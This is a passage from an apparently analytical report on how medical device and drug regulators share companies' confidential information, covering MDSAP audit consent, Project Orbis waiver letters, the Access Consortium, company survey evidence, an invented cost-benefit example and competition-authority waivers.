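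Auditors put this consent into their standard terms. The German firm DQS MED's 2016 terms repeat the IMDRF wording almost exactly: a customer that signs a contract also "assents" to regulators attending its audits and reading its product documents. SAI Global's *Sector Specific Scheme Requirements MDSAP*, issued in 2020, tells clients that SAI Global must give regulators its reports and that those regulators may pass them on. It adds that future revisions of the programme's standards will bind the parties, so the regulators could apparently widen the sharing without anyone signing again. Neither document gives a client a way to withdraw its consent to sharing and stay certified.

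This is much broader than FDA's general waiver letter, because the auditors' terms don't limit the recipients to a fixed list. If the United Kingdom became a full member, for example, a contract that a company signed in 2020 would probably already cover British officials. MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom and South Korea expressed interest in full membership at the programme's forum in June.

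In another respect the consent is narrower, because it covers audit records rather than a whole application for approval. But those records may describe a manufacturing process, so the consent comes close to the blanket consent that FDA was seeking in 1999. FDA would have had to persuade companies to volunteer that consent, whereas under the programme's rules an auditor cannot take on a company that refuses to give it.

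### Who can read the reports

Full members read the reports on a shared online portal, so one member seldom needs to ask another for a copy. Affiliates have no access to the portal, according to FDA's *MDSAP Roles and Responsibilities* (2024). They receive a list of participating factories and must ask the manufacturer for any report they want. A company that has accepted sharing among the five members can still decide whether to give a report to Kenya or Malaysia, although approval there may take longer if it refuses.

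Regulators outside the programme can also ask for a copy of a particular report, either from the manufacturer or from a member with which they have a confidentiality agreement. The manufacturer's contract already permits the member to send it. FDA's answers to common questions and the two auditors' terms contain no promise that anyone will tell the manufacturer.

A company can leave a country's rules out of its audit if it does not intend to sell there. That country's regulator can probably still read the report, since every full member has full access to the portal. For example, a firm that sells infusion pumps only in Canada and Australia could skip the Brazilian requirements, but Brazilian officials could apparently still read the report on its factory.

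Oddly, the company has more control when it changes auditors. The old firm needs its consent before handing past reports to the new one.

### Optional in four countries, compulsory in Canada

| Member | What a company gains from taking part | Can it sell without taking part? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | The report counts as evidence for approval | Yes |
| Brazil | The report can replace a factory inspection for higher-risk devices | Yes, but the regulator is considering a change for foreign manufacturers |
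| Canada | A licence for devices in Classes II, III and IV | Only devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class |
| Japan | The report can exempt a factory from an on-site inspection | Yes |
| United States | The report can replace routine inspections | Yes |

A company that refuses the auditor's terms can still sell in four of the five countries, though it should expect more visits from their inspectors. In Canada, it cannot get or keep a licence for any device above the lowest risk class.

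A company that signs in order to sell its devices in Canada probably still does so voluntarily in law, because it knows the terms and can sell elsewhere. Regulators attach conditions to every licence, and a drug company that must hand over its trial data to sell a drug has not been coerced in any ordinary sense.

But that condition lets a country judge a product its own citizens will use. Canada could judge a factory from an auditor's report without letting American, Brazilian and Japanese officials read it too. Canada does benefit from the wider sharing, because the members divide the work of supervising auditors and would be unlikely to do so if they couldn't use the results. Even so, a company that sells only in Canada lets foreign officials read its report because it can't buy the audit otherwise. A small Canadian manufacturer could hardly give up the Canadian market to avoid this, though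 a large American one might.

The signature is therefore valid permission but poor evidence that the company is willing to share. Compulsion does help companies that worry about competitors, because a rival selling the same kind of device in Canada has to accept the same terms.

Brazil may follow Canada in making participation compulsory. Anvisa, the Brazilian regulator, included this change for foreign device manufacturers in its agenda for 2026 and 2027 (*Portaria N° 1.484, de 15 de dezembro de 2025*, 2025). *MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil* (Levy, Pilgrim and Loh, April 2026) explains that Anvisa would first have to hold a public consultation and get its board's approval. It also reports that 65% of the manufacturing certificates Brazil publishes already rest on these audits. That figure may overstate voluntary support, because many of those companies may have needed the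 audit for Canada anyway, and using the same report in Brazil would then have taken little extra work.

### How many factories take part

The programme had 7,357 active sites in mid-2025, 4.2% more than a year earlier. *Using MDSAP in reliance* (Ishibashi, 2026) counts 31,426 audits in 82 countries between January 2018 and May 2025. FDA's Kimberly Lewandowski-Walker, whose slides appear with Ishibashi's, gave a total of 7,646 sites in March 2026.

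Most of the growth came early. The programme had about 800 sites at the end of 2017 and 4,700 at the end of 2019 (dates are counted back by quarter from mid-2025 on Ishibashi's chart). The next 2,700 sites took more than five years to add. Canada was replacing its older certification scheme with the programme in 2018 and 2019, which suggests that its requirement brought in many of the participants. But the programme had only recently finished its pilot and might have grown quickly without Canada.

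The American figures support the same conclusion. Only 53% of the sites in the March 2026 total are on FDA's register, so nearly half presumably joined because of other markets. The number of participants that sell nothing in Canada would be a better measure of willingness, but the slides do not include it.

### Benefits and complaints

The main attraction is fewer inspections, because FDA can take participants off its routine inspection plan. Participants also have a month to respond fully to a serious audit finding, compared with 15 working days after an FDA inspection. If FDA has sent a warning letter about a general manufacturing failure, such as having no procedure for complaints, it can sometimes close the matter on the basis of a good audit report.

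In a 2024 survey in Japan, 85% of respondents said the programme had let them reduce on-site audits, and 67.5% saw a cost benefit. Ishibashi's slides do not give the number of respondents, which could be as low as 40 based on these percentages. Some companies evidently had fewer audits but saw no cost benefit, perhaps because they pay for the shared audit every year.

Manufacturers complained to the regulators that the grading system was too complex to understand, and the regulators responded with another document explaining how to use it. FDA's list of common questions includes no complaint about confidentiality, although regulators wrote the list and may have left some complaints out.

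### From an audit finding to action abroad

Under the programme's rules, a finding at one factory can have consequences in several countries. When an auditor sends an urgent five-day notice, each regulator decides what to do and tells the others. Brazil may open an investigation, inspect the factory or suspend the product. In the United States, a report can lead to a meeting with the company or an FDA inspection.

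FDA can do less when it has only an auditor's report. Auditors must describe their evidence but do not have to collect it the way FDA's inspectors do, so FDA said in 2022 that it would take only advisory action, such as sending a warning letter, based on a report alone. It would need its own inspection before going to court. In 2026 Lewandowski-Walker also listed import alerts, which let FDA stop a company's products at the border. These alerts could matter a great deal to a foreign manufacturer. Participants accounted for 37% of the device shipments FDA recorded in 2025, counted by product line.

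South Korea has the most mechanical rule. Its regulator usually accepts a report in place of a site visit, but inspects the factory itself if the auditor recorded one grade 5 failing or at least two grade 4 failings. Companies submitted 54 reports or certificates there in 2025, and the regulator waived its first on-site inspection in 40 cases.

In those 40 cases, a foreign audit changed what a regulator did by sparing companies an inspection. The slides also describe how regulators can take stricter action because of an audit, but they do not name any factory where an auditor's finding led a regulator abroad to suspend a device or block its import, or count such cases. Some have probably occurred among more than 31,000 audits, but the published figures cannot show whether sharing often catches dangerous products or mostly saves inspectors' time.

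### One application form for two regulators

The audit programme covers factories and leaves each country to decide whether a device is safe and works. FDA and Health Canada have also tried a common application for the devices themselves, using eSTAR, an interactive PDF form that guides a company through its submission. FDA (2023) announced in January that the joint pilot had reached its limit of nine participants.

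To apply, a company emailed both agencies its contact details, the device's name and product codes, and a statement that it would submit the same device to both within six months. Neither FDA's nor Health Canada's instructions asked for a waiver. The agencies didn't need one to receive the application, because the company sent it to both directly.

The pilot was therefore more a joint submission than a joint review. Each country charged its usual fees, and review times stayed the same. The two files could also end up different, because a company answered FDA's follow-up questions by revising the form but answered Health Canada's separately, outside the pilot. If FDA's reviewers had wanted to discuss the manufacturing process with their Canadian colleagues, they would probably still have needed the company's written permission, even though both agencies had received the same description of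 the process.

Prawdzik (2025), in *Health Canada Regulatory and Policy Updates*, reported positive results from the joint pilot and a separate Canadian one. Most companies found the form easy to use, and Health Canada's staff saw little difference between these applications and ordinary ones. In August 2025 Health Canada opened another pilot on its own, for 30 participants. It also planned to require IMDRF's common table of contents, whose structure eSTAR follows, for all but the lowest-risk devices from January 2026. Both agencies still list the joint pilot as full on their pages. A company can now prepare much the same file for both countries, but it must still apply to each separately.

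## From 2019: consent in concurrent reviews of cancer drugs

In the eSTAR pilot, companies sent two regulators the same device file, but each regulator reviewed it alone. Project Orbis lets regulators confer about a cancer drug while they review it. FDA started the programme in May 2019, and participating companies sign a waiver for each partner regulator.

The first Orbis review involved FDA and the Australian and Canadian regulators. It covered two existing drugs, lenvatinib and pembrolizumab, used together against cancer of the womb lining. FDA staff wrote in December 2020 that FDA and the Australian regulator had approved the combination on 17 September 2019, and Health Canada three days later. Health Canada approved it for a slightly different use. Brazil, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have since joined Orbis.

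### From nomination to the letters

FDA's reviewers can nominate an application for Orbis, or the company can ask to take part. To ask, a company fills in FDA's *Project Orbis (PO) Request for Participation and Global Submission Plan*, attaches up to two pages of its main trial results, and says when it expects to file in each country. FDA generally looks for drugs that would qualify for priority review, its faster track for treatments that significantly improve on existing ones.

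FDA then asks its partners whether they want to join the review. A partner can decline, for instance because it has no reviewers free. FDA tells the company which partners have accepted, and the company then signs the letters.

FDA's answers to common questions are not entirely clear about the timing of the letters. In one answer, FDA approaches the partners first and the company signs once they have accepted. In another, FDA says a company should send letters with its request, and that FDA will share the submission plan with partners so they can set staff aside. If FDA followed the first answer literally, partners might see a company's filing plans, and perhaps its unpublished results, before the company had signed anything. A company that submits the form presumably expects this, but a cautious one would send the letters with the form.

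### What the regulators exchange

How closely the regulators work together depends mainly on when the partner receives its application. In the presentation *International Regulatory Collaboration*, de Claro (2023), the FDA official who coordinated the programme, describes three types of review.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company files with the partner | Within a month of filing with FDA | More than a month after filing with FDA, but normally during its review | Any time after filing with FDA, typically after FDA has approved the drug |
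| Does the partner receive FDA's reviews? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do the regulators hold joint review meetings? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the partner attend FDA's own review meetings? | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |

In a Type A or B review, the regulators hold regular conference calls. They often work from a document called the Assessment Aid, in which the company presents its data and position and FDA adds its assessment. FDA also shares its analysis of the trial data. That analysis is valuable to smaller regulators because FDA's reviewers go through the full datasets, and FDA had more than 280 full-time cancer staff in 2023, including 40 statisticians.

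Suppose Harrow Lane, the invented company with the lung cancer tablet, has filed with FDA, Health Canada and Swissmedic. A Canadian reviewer notices signs of liver damage in several patients and drafts a question. Health Canada normally shows the draft to FDA and Swissmedic, which can improve it or say they have already asked something similar. Health Canada then sends the question to Harrow Lane's Canadian office. The company must send its answer to all three regulators, so it can't discuss the liver problem with Health Canada alone.

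FDA can approve the tablet while Harrow Lane is still answering Canada's question, and Canada can later refuse the tablet. Swissmedic's review period keeps running while it waits for a reply. Each regulator negotiates its own label.

Harrow Lane's letters authorise only FDA to share. When Health Canada shows its draft question to Swissmedic, it presumably relies on Canadian law and on the mutual confidentiality agreements among Orbis partners described in *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries*.

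The partners already have most of the company's data, because the company has filed with them directly. The waiver mainly gives them FDA's opinion of the data, including doubts that its reviewers have not yet settled, and anything in the American file that the company didn't send elsewhere. This probably helps a company with a strong drug, but if FDA's reviewers are unhappy with the trial, the company may prefer the other regulators to reach their own view.

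*Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) reports that Type C is the most common type. The partner takes no part in FDA's discussions and mostly gets written reviews of a drug that FDA has already approved. The company risks less by consenting at that point, since FDA has settled its doubts well enough to approve the drug.

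### Leaving out a country

FDA encourages companies to file with every interested partner but lets each company decide. On its request form, FDA asks the company why it left out any partner and whether it would reconsider if that partner were interested.

The answers could be the best existing record of why companies choose some countries and not others. But FDA shares the submission plan with the partners, and the explanations are part of the same form. A company that left out Brazil because it feared a leak would apparently be telling the Brazilian regulator so, and might therefore write, more tactfully, that it had no plans to launch there. FDA also does not appear to publish the answers.

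A company can also sign a letter for a regulator that is not taking part in the review. FDA doesn't require this but recommends it to companies that plan to apply to that regulator later, because FDA could then send the regulator a minimally redacted review. If Harrow Lane left Singapore out of the joint review but hoped to sell the tablet there in two years, it could sign a letter now so that the Singaporean reviewers wouldn't receive a heavily redacted review. As usual, Harrow Lane would need a new letter for any later supplement.

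Skerritt and colleagues, some of them at the drug company Eli Lilly, would go further. They report that one reason regulators rely mainly on EMA's reports is that unredacted reports are hard to get from FDA. When the same company is applying in both countries, they suggest that FDA redact only secrets belonging to someone else. This would help with routine cases, but a company may have good reasons to show one regulator something it has not shown another, and it would lose that choice unless FDA still asked the company first.

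The one public sign of late letters is FDA's warning that its list of Orbis approvals may omit some Type C drugs for a time while companies finalise their submission plans and authorisation letters. FDA does not say how many drugs are waiting or for how long. A company may simply have been too busy to finish its letter, so the delays are not evidence of refusals.

### New drugs and proprietary information

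Orbis at first covered only new uses of drugs already on the market, as Avalere Health's *Bolstering Patient Access* noted after the first approval. FDA said then that it would talk with its partners about joint reviews of entirely new drugs, but that the process "may be more complex due to proprietary information involved".

The caution was reasonable, because the file for a new drug contains the whole manufacturing process, including trade secrets. When a company applies for a new use, regulators that have already approved the drug know how the company makes it, and the new material is mostly trial results.

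FDA overcame the difficulty within seven months. On 17 April 2020 it approved tucatinib, a breast cancer drug that no country had approved before. Switzerland approved it 20 days later, Singapore after 32 days, Canada after 49 and Australia after 115. By November 2023, about a third of Orbis projects concerned new drugs. De Claro's slides also indicate that a special template for assessing product quality was used for half of the new non-biological drugs, so the programme evidently covered manufacturing as well as trial results.

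FDA has not explained why it changed its mind. The waiver is a likely reason, because it covers trade secrets whether the drug is new or old. The practical difficulty may also have been smaller than FDA expected, because a company that applies in five countries has to describe its manufacturing process to all five regulators anyway.

New drugs are still a minority of Orbis approvals. The annual report of FDA's cancer centre lists 19 Orbis approvals in 2025, three for new products and 16 for new uses. The centre approved 17 novel cancer medicines and 38 new uses in total that year, so Orbis covered at most 18% of the novel medicines but about 42% of the new uses.

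The types of companies applying explain the difference more simply than secrecy does. Large companies often seek new uses for drugs they already sell around the world, whereas a new drug may come from a small company that is applying for the first time. Skerritt and colleagues observe that small biotechnology companies may focus on the United States and Europe, and EMA is not a full Orbis partner. Three approvals are also too few to establish a trend.

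### How many applications and countries

The figures for Orbis are easy to misread because sources count different things. A "project" is one drug for one use. An "application" is a filing with one regulator, so one project produces several. In its first year, to June 2020, Orbis received 60 applications for 16 projects, which led to 38 approvals.

The most widely quoted total is 369 applications, with an average of three countries taking part in each review. *FDA notes “continued growth” of Orbis collaborative review program* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports both figures from de Claro's talk on 1 November 2023. De Claro's slides give three as the median, not the average, and count 80 projects in three and a half years. The talk took place four and a half years after the launch, so the 80 projects and the 369 applications may cover different periods. Eglovitch also reports 27 applications for 2020,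 which is hard to reconcile with FDA's 60 for the first year unless the 27 were projects.

Skerritt and colleagues report that FDA had approved 101 medicines or new uses through Orbis by early September 2024, and that 88 of those had also been approved by at least one partner. Adding the 19 from 2025 brings the American total to at least 120 by the end of that year. *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway*, a Canadian paper from 2026, says Health Canada had by then reviewed nearly 80 drugs or uses through the programme.

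Companies don't file in every partner country. The median was three countries, while Orbis had seven partners in 2023, or eight regulators including FDA. By August 2024, Canada had approved 70 of the products, Australia 64, and the other partners fewer. These figures don't measure reluctance to share, because a partner may have declined to join, a company may have had no business there, and some partners joined later than others. A company could also have filed in a country outside Orbis.

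### Whether approvals came sooner

At the time of de Claro's talk, companies had filed with a partner a median of 1.9 months after filing with FDA, and the partner had decided a median of 5.8 months after FDA did. These figures alone do not show whether Orbis helped, because they do not include how long other cancer drugs took.

Skerritt and colleagues compare Orbis drugs with other cancer drugs that went to the same regulators. Their figures come from the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a research group that tracks approval times.

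| Partner | Reduction in the delay between filing with FDA and filing with the partner | Difference in the partner's review time |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 395 days | 23 days longer |
| Brazil | 90 days | 50 days longer |
| Canada | 165 days | 77 days shorter |
| Israel | 75 days | 2 days longer |
| Singapore | 39 days | 94 days shorter |
| Switzerland | 233 days | 120 days shorter |

Companies filed sooner with all six regulators, and more than a year sooner in Australia. An Australian official said at a conference in 2022 that Orbis had "exceeded our expectations" in encouraging earlier filing, according to Citeline's *Australian Regulator On The Highs & Lows Of Project Orbis*.

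But a company doesn't need a waiver to file sooner. It could apply in Australia on the day it files with FDA without letting the two regulators discuss the application. If sharing itself saves time, the saving should appear mainly in the reviews, which were shorter in three countries and longer in the other three. Sharing may still have encouraged companies to file early, for example if they expected fewer duplicate questions. The figures don't separate that effect from the benefit of having a programme that asks companies to coordinate their filings across countries.

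The comparison also favours Orbis because FDA selects drugs that look unusually promising. FDA finished its own reviews of Orbis drugs in 215 days, against 240 for other cancer drugs, even though it also had to coordinate the partners. Skerritt and colleagues attribute this to priority review. Priority review could also have shortened reviews abroad. Health Canada expects Orbis drugs to meet the criteria for one of its own faster pathways, and *Assessing the Opportunity* cites a study that found they offered greater clinical benefit than other drugs. A better test would compare Orbis drugs only with other cancer drugs that received priority review.

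Orbis therefore probably brought some drugs to partner countries sooner, mainly because companies applied there sooner. There is much less evidence that exchanging confidential reviews sped this up.

### The Access Consortium and OPEN

Two other schemes allow concurrent reviews of medicines for a wider range of diseases. In the Access Consortium, the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom divide the work of reviewing a drug. Through OPEN, EMA lets WHO and the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland follow its reviews. OPEN began with COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and in 2023 EMA extended it to other medicines, such as those for drug-resistant infections or a high unmet medical need.

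| | Project Orbis | Access Consortium | OPEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company files | Similar applications with FDA and the partners it chooses | The same dossier with each participating regulator, apart from a country-specific part | Applications that EMA and the partners evaluate in parallel |
| How the regulators work | Each does its own review and they compare notes | One regulator usually reviews each shared part and the others check its report | Each does its own review and partners attend some EMA meetings |
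| Sharing the company has to accept | Everything in FDA's file on the application, under a signed letter for each partner | Assessment reports and questions passing between the participating regulators | EMA's discussions and information reaching the partners during the review |

The last row describes what each scheme involves in practice. Skerritt and colleagues explain how Access and OPEN work but do not mention a letter like FDA's for either. The regulators may obtain consent in another form, or rely on their confidentiality agreements. EMA does require explicit authorisation for joint scientific advice with FDA, so companies in OPEN probably agree to something in writing.

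A company has less room to limit sharing under Access than under Orbis. An Orbis partner does its own review, so a company could in principle ask FDA to accept a narrower letter and the partner would still have a complete application, though FDA might not agree. In Access, the regulators depend on each other's reports. If the Swiss regulator reviews the manufacturing process for all five, a company can't keep the Swiss report from Canada without leaving a gap in the Canadian review. The company has also had to give Canada the same manufacturing details already.

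Some Access regulators want very extensive manufacturing data, and Skerritt and colleagues say this can lead a company to avoid the scheme or apply to only some of its member regulators. They attribute the problem to differing requirements and extra work. They add that many companies organise regulatory staff by region, which makes it awkward to deal with a consortium spread over four continents. Neither explanation involves distrust of a regulator, though a company might well be less willing to hand over manufacturing data that it also regards as secret.

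Access had led to 60 approvals of new medicines by the end of 2023. Between 2019 and 2023, companies submitted Access drugs to member regulators 68 to 93 days after submitting them to FDA, compared with 330 to 467 days for other drugs. Reviews were five days shorter in Canada, 27 in Australia, 86 in Singapore and 102 in Switzerland. As with Orbis, much of the gain came from earlier filing, and companies chose which drugs to submit. Skerritt and colleagues found no comparable statistics for OPEN.

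### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, FDA brought all seven of its Orbis partners together in person for the first time, along with two observer agencies. Other regulators wanted to join, but in April 2026 FDA still said in its FAQ that it was "unable to increase the number of countries" and was looking for other ways to work with them. FDA gave no reason. In 2023, De Claro had listed difficulties with expansion, including time zones, translation and differences in how regulators count review time. Every new partner also adds to FDA's work as coordinator.

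The halt ended, at least for Japan, when it joined on 10 September 2026. Japan had been an observer since 2022, according to the journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *抗がん剤審査の国際枠組み「Project Orbis」に日本が正式参加 ドラッグ・ロス28品目中10品目はがん*. By October, FDA had added Japan's regulator to its list of partners and to its instructions for authorisation letters. A company with an application already under review would need to sign a new letter before FDA could send its file to Japan under the programme.

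FDA has also led a gene therapy pilot called CoGenT, in which EMA and regulators from Japan, Canada and Switzerland can attend FDA's meetings and discuss its reviews. Skerritt and colleagues want similar schemes for other diseases.

Japan's health ministry hopes that joining Orbis will reduce "drug loss", its term for medicines that companies sell abroad but never develop for Japan. The ministry counted 28 medicines approved in the United States or Europe between January 2021 and March 2023 that no company had begun developing in Japan by March 2025. Ten were for cancer, including drugs for diagnosis and side effects, though the ministry gave only two of the ten its highest priority. Orbis may make it easier for a company to apply in Japan and the United States at the same time. It cannot help if a drug's maker doesn't want to sell it in Japan, because FDA's reviews are of little use to a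 regulator that has received no application.

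## Why companies agree and when they refuse

A company that joins Project Orbis has evidently decided that earlier approval abroad is worth letting other regulators see FDA's reviews. Companies rarely explain these decisions publicly, and no survey appears to have asked drug companies why they signed or refused a waiver. The closest evidence comes from surveys about joint reviews and reliance, and from competition authorities, which ask merging companies to sign very similar waivers.

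### What companies hope to gain

Companies agree mainly to get faster approvals. In a survey of 42 drug companies in early 2023, 95% said reliance shortened approval times and 86% said it reduced the number of questions they had to answer. Two-thirds said it helped them keep a medicine's official product information the same in different countries. Colmagne Poulard, Ausborn and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Reliance into Action*. They mostly work for drug companies or EMA. Both the companies and EMA want other regulators to rely on EMA's assessments, so the enthusiasm is unsurprising.

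Drug companies gave similar answers in a survey about joint reviews by the Access Consortium's five regulators. Trade associations sent the survey to 164 of the companies' national offices in autumn 2022, and 108 replied, including 41 that had taken part in a joint review. Of those 41, 30 valued near-simultaneous approval in several countries, 25 mentioned a shorter review, and 25 mentioned fewer questions, according to *Industry Perceptions and Experiences with the Access Consortium New Active Substance Work-Sharing* (Geraci, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The most common answer, given by 31, was gaining experience of a new procedure, a motive that will presumably fade as the procedure becomes familiar.

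These views came from national offices, whose interests differ a little from their headquarters'. Respondents added that joint reviews had the benefit of keeping their country among the first to receive the company's applications. An office in Singapore gains if the company applies there early, but a leak would harm the whole company. Headquarters may therefore be more cautious than the survey suggests.

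AstraZeneca's actions are better evidence than survey answers. In 2024 it invited 21 regulators to rely on EMA's assessment of a new use for one of its lung cancer drugs, and gave 19 of them EMA's final report with only personal data removed. Thirteen formally joined the pilot. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* (Litsiou, Snow and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by people at AstraZeneca, reports that nine of the thirteen approved the new use within the eight-month target, taking an average of 4.8 months instead of their usual 7.8. The participating regulators asked six questions in total, compared with nine about the drug's previous new use.

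The average of 4.8 months leaves out the four slowest participants, two of which still hadn't decided when the article appeared. Six other regulators received EMA's report without formally joining, and some were even faster. Oman took a week instead of eight months. The report may have helped them too, but the pilot's timetable can't be why they were fast.

AstraZeneca also handed over the report only after EMA had approved the new use, so it knew that the conclusions were favourable. Letting EMA's reviewers discuss their doubts with 21 other regulators before the approval would have been riskier. Companies take that kind of risk when they ask for joint scientific advice. FDA and EMA officials said in March 2022 that joint advice saved companies time and resources (Eglovitch, 2022, *FDA, EMA tout benefits of parallel scientific advice program*), but few companies have asked for it.

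### Reasons for holding back

The Access survey also covered 67 offices that had never taken part in a joint review. They could choose several reasons.

| Reason for not taking part | Share of the 67 offices |
|---|---|
| Risk that the regulators would reach different decisions | 39% |
| Process too complicated to manage | 37% |
| Different requirements and review practices | 36% |
| Staff and cost | 30% |
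| Slower than a national review | 22% |
| Other reasons | 48% |

The list of options did not include confidentiality. Respondents could have raised it under "other reasons", but the ones that Geraci and colleagues mention are practical, such as having no suitable product, not knowing the procedure, or wanting FDA and EMA to take part. Geraci and colleagues reported only the answers that were common or seemed most relevant, so a few offices may have complained about leaks. Still, 70 of the 108 offices saw a benefit in a scheme more like Orbis, in which regulators could share reviews without formally dividing the work, so sharing was probably not their main worry.

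That is reassuring only about rich countries with well-established regulators. The survey of 42 companies covered reliance in a much wider range of countries, and 34% of respondents cited the lack of a confidentiality agreement between the two regulators as an obstacle. Some may have feared weak protection abroad, while others may have been willing to share but found that the regulator couldn't do so without an agreement. Similarly, the 54% who named unredacted assessment reports as an obstacle may have disliked handing over such reports or had trouble getting them.

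Companies that admit to fearing the spread of one regulator's doubts are harder to find. The most common complaint in the Access survey was almost the opposite, that regulators reviewing a drug together might disagree. A company might worry that a disagreement would draw attention to the one refusal, or it might simply think a joint review is not worth the trouble without a joint answer. The preference for separate discussions on Vetter's slide fits that fear better, although the slide doesn't explain it. Surveys probably understate the fear, because a company that mentions it more or less admits that a regulator has found something wrong.

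Pricing can also make a company less interested in sharing. Some governments set a drug's price partly by looking at what other countries pay, so a company may want to launch first where prices are high. Early approval in a low-price country is then of little use. But a waiver doesn't oblige a company to launch a drug, so pricing reduces the benefit of signing without adding much risk. Of the 41 offices that had used Access, 33 said it had no effect on how soon they settled a price and public funding, six reported a positive effect and two a negative one.

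Finally, a company may be unable to consent because a partner or supplier owns some of the data. WHO's form allows for this, but a company given a less flexible form might not sign until it heard from its partner's lawyers.

### A simple decision rule

A company that has the right to sign a waiver should agree when its expected gain from faster approval exceeds its expected losses from leaks and from one regulator's objections spreading to others. An expected gain or loss is its size multiplied by the chance that it happens.

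Harrow Lane, the invented maker of the lung cancer tablet, is deciding whether to let FDA share its file with Health Canada. It thinks sharing has a 50% chance of bringing Canadian approval forward by four months, and each month of earlier sales is worth $5m. It puts the chance of a leak at 0.1% and the damage at $500m. Sharing also carries a 10% chance that Health Canada will adopt an FDA objection it would otherwise have missed, which would cost Harrow Lane $60m in extra trials and lost sales.

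| | Chance | Amount | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval four months sooner | 0.5 | $20m | $10m gain |
| Leak | 0.001 | $500m | $0.5m loss |
| Objection spreads | 0.1 | $60m | $6m loss |

The expected losses add up to $6.5m, so Harrow Lane should sign. Then FDA's reviewers ask awkward questions about liver damage, and the chance of a costly objection doubles to 0.2. The expected losses rise to $12.5m, so Harrow Lane should now refuse. The decision changes from signing to refusing when the chance of an objection reaches about 0.16.

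Leaks make little difference to this choice, even though a leak would cost eight times as much as an objection. If Health Canada could guarantee that nothing would leak, Harrow Lane would be only $0.5m better off and would still refuse in the second case. In the first case, the chance of a leak would have to rise to 0.008 to cancel out the benefit of signing. Leaks matter more to a company with a very valuable manufacturing secret. If a leak would cost $5 billion, the expected losses in the first case would be $11m and the company should refuse.

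Timing can matter more than confidentiality. If Harrow Lane waited until FDA approved the tablet, the chance of an objection spreading might fall to 0.02, and the expected losses to $1.7m. Signing would then be worthwhile even if it saved only two or three weeks on average. This may be one reason the most common type of Orbis review starts after FDA's approval, though companies also file late for reasons unrelated to sharing.

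All these numbers are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate them, partly because FDA does not disclose its record of foreign leaks. The rule also leaves out patients. If FDA's reviewers are right about the liver damage, the objection would cost Harrow Lane $60m but benefit Canadians who might otherwise take the tablet. A company therefore has the most reason to refuse a waiver when the file would be most useful to another regulator.

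### What a refusal reveals

Health Canada could work this out too, and might suspect any company that refused. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this kind of argument in separate 1981 papers. They argued that when sellers know how good their products are and can prove it, but can't get away with lying, buyers have good reason to treat a seller's silence as bad news.

Suppose five companies have FDA reviews that would score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the most favorable. Health Canada knows the range of scores but can't see a company's review unless the company signs a waiver. If nobody signs, it assumes that each company has the average score of 3. The companies with scores of 4 and 5 sign to show that they are better than that. The average of the remaining three is now 2, so the company with a 3 has a reason to sign too. That leaves scores of 1 and 2, with an average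 of 1.5, so the company with a 2 also signs. Only the company with the worst review doesn't sign, and Health Canada can infer that its score is 1.

The argument assumes that sharing has no downside for the company and that everyone knows the company could share if it wanted to. Neither assumption quite holds for waivers. Sharing carries some risk of a leak, even for a company with a very positive review, and a company may lack the right to share a partner's data. It may also have no plans to sell in the other country, or too few staff to answer another regulator's questions. When such reasons are common, regulators can infer much less from a refusal.

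Suppose a foreign regulator asks 1,000 companies for waivers, and FDA's files on 100 of them describe a serious problem that the regulator doesn't know about. Of those 100 companies, 60 refuse. Of the other 900, 270 (30%) refuse for innocent reasons. So 60 of the 330 companies that refuse, or 18%, have a serious problem the regulator doesn't know about. That is higher than the 10% among all the companies, so a refusal is some evidence of a problem, but a regulator that assumed every refusal meant a serious problem would be wrong about four times out of five.

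If only 2% of the 900 companies without a serious problem refused for innocent reasons, the regulator would receive 78 refusals, and 77% of them would come from companies with a serious problem. A refusal is therefore strong evidence of a problem only where nearly every company without one signs. Signing doesn't prove that a company has no problem, either. In the first version, 40 of the 670 companies that signed had a serious one.

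Nobody has published the figures needed for this calculation on real waivers. The Access survey suggests that innocent reasons for avoiding joint reviews are common, and companies probably have similar reasons for leaving waiver letters unsigned. A regulator could learn more from a company's signing history, since a company that had signed for its last ten drugs and refused for the eleventh would deserve more suspicion than one that never signed. A regulator could also offer a narrower waiver. If the company says it is worried only about its manufacturing process, it should have little objection to sharing FDA's review of the patient trials.

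### Waivers in merger cases

Competition authorities have more experience asking for waivers and have surveyed each other about it. When two large companies want to merge, they often need permission from authorities in several countries, which check whether the merger would harm customers by reducing competition. Each authority collects internal documents and business data that it must keep confidential. A waiver lets it discuss this material with another authority reviewing the same merger.

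The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) typically asks for a waiver when authorities elsewhere are investigating the same merger, according to the page for the CMA's *Confidentiality waiver template* (2020). The letter names the receiving authority and covers documents, statements and data from the merging company. It has no expiry date, like the FDA's template, but unlike the FDA's, it doesn't ask the company to hold the authority harmless, and it lets the company withhold documents protected by legal privilege, mainly confidential exchanges with its lawyers, if it identifies them. The company also confirms it has its affiliates' consent where necessary.

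The CMA letter preserves any power the CMA has to disclose information without consent, so the company does not have a complete veto. If the company later seeks permission from more authorities, it must tell the CMA and be willing to discuss extending the waiver to them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Department of Justice, which share responsibility for mergers, have a similar letter, the *Model Waiver of Confidentiality* (2015). Under it, they treat information from a foreign authority as if they had asked the company for it themselves. With some exceptions, they return documents on request or destroy them when they close an investigation, which is a clearer commitment than Health Canada made to FDA. They intend companies to use the standard wording in almost all civil cases, and senior staff must review any narrower version. The International Competition Network (ICN), a group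 of competition authorities, has a more flexible form and notes that companies may limit a waiver to particular issues, such as the changes to a merger that each authority is considering.

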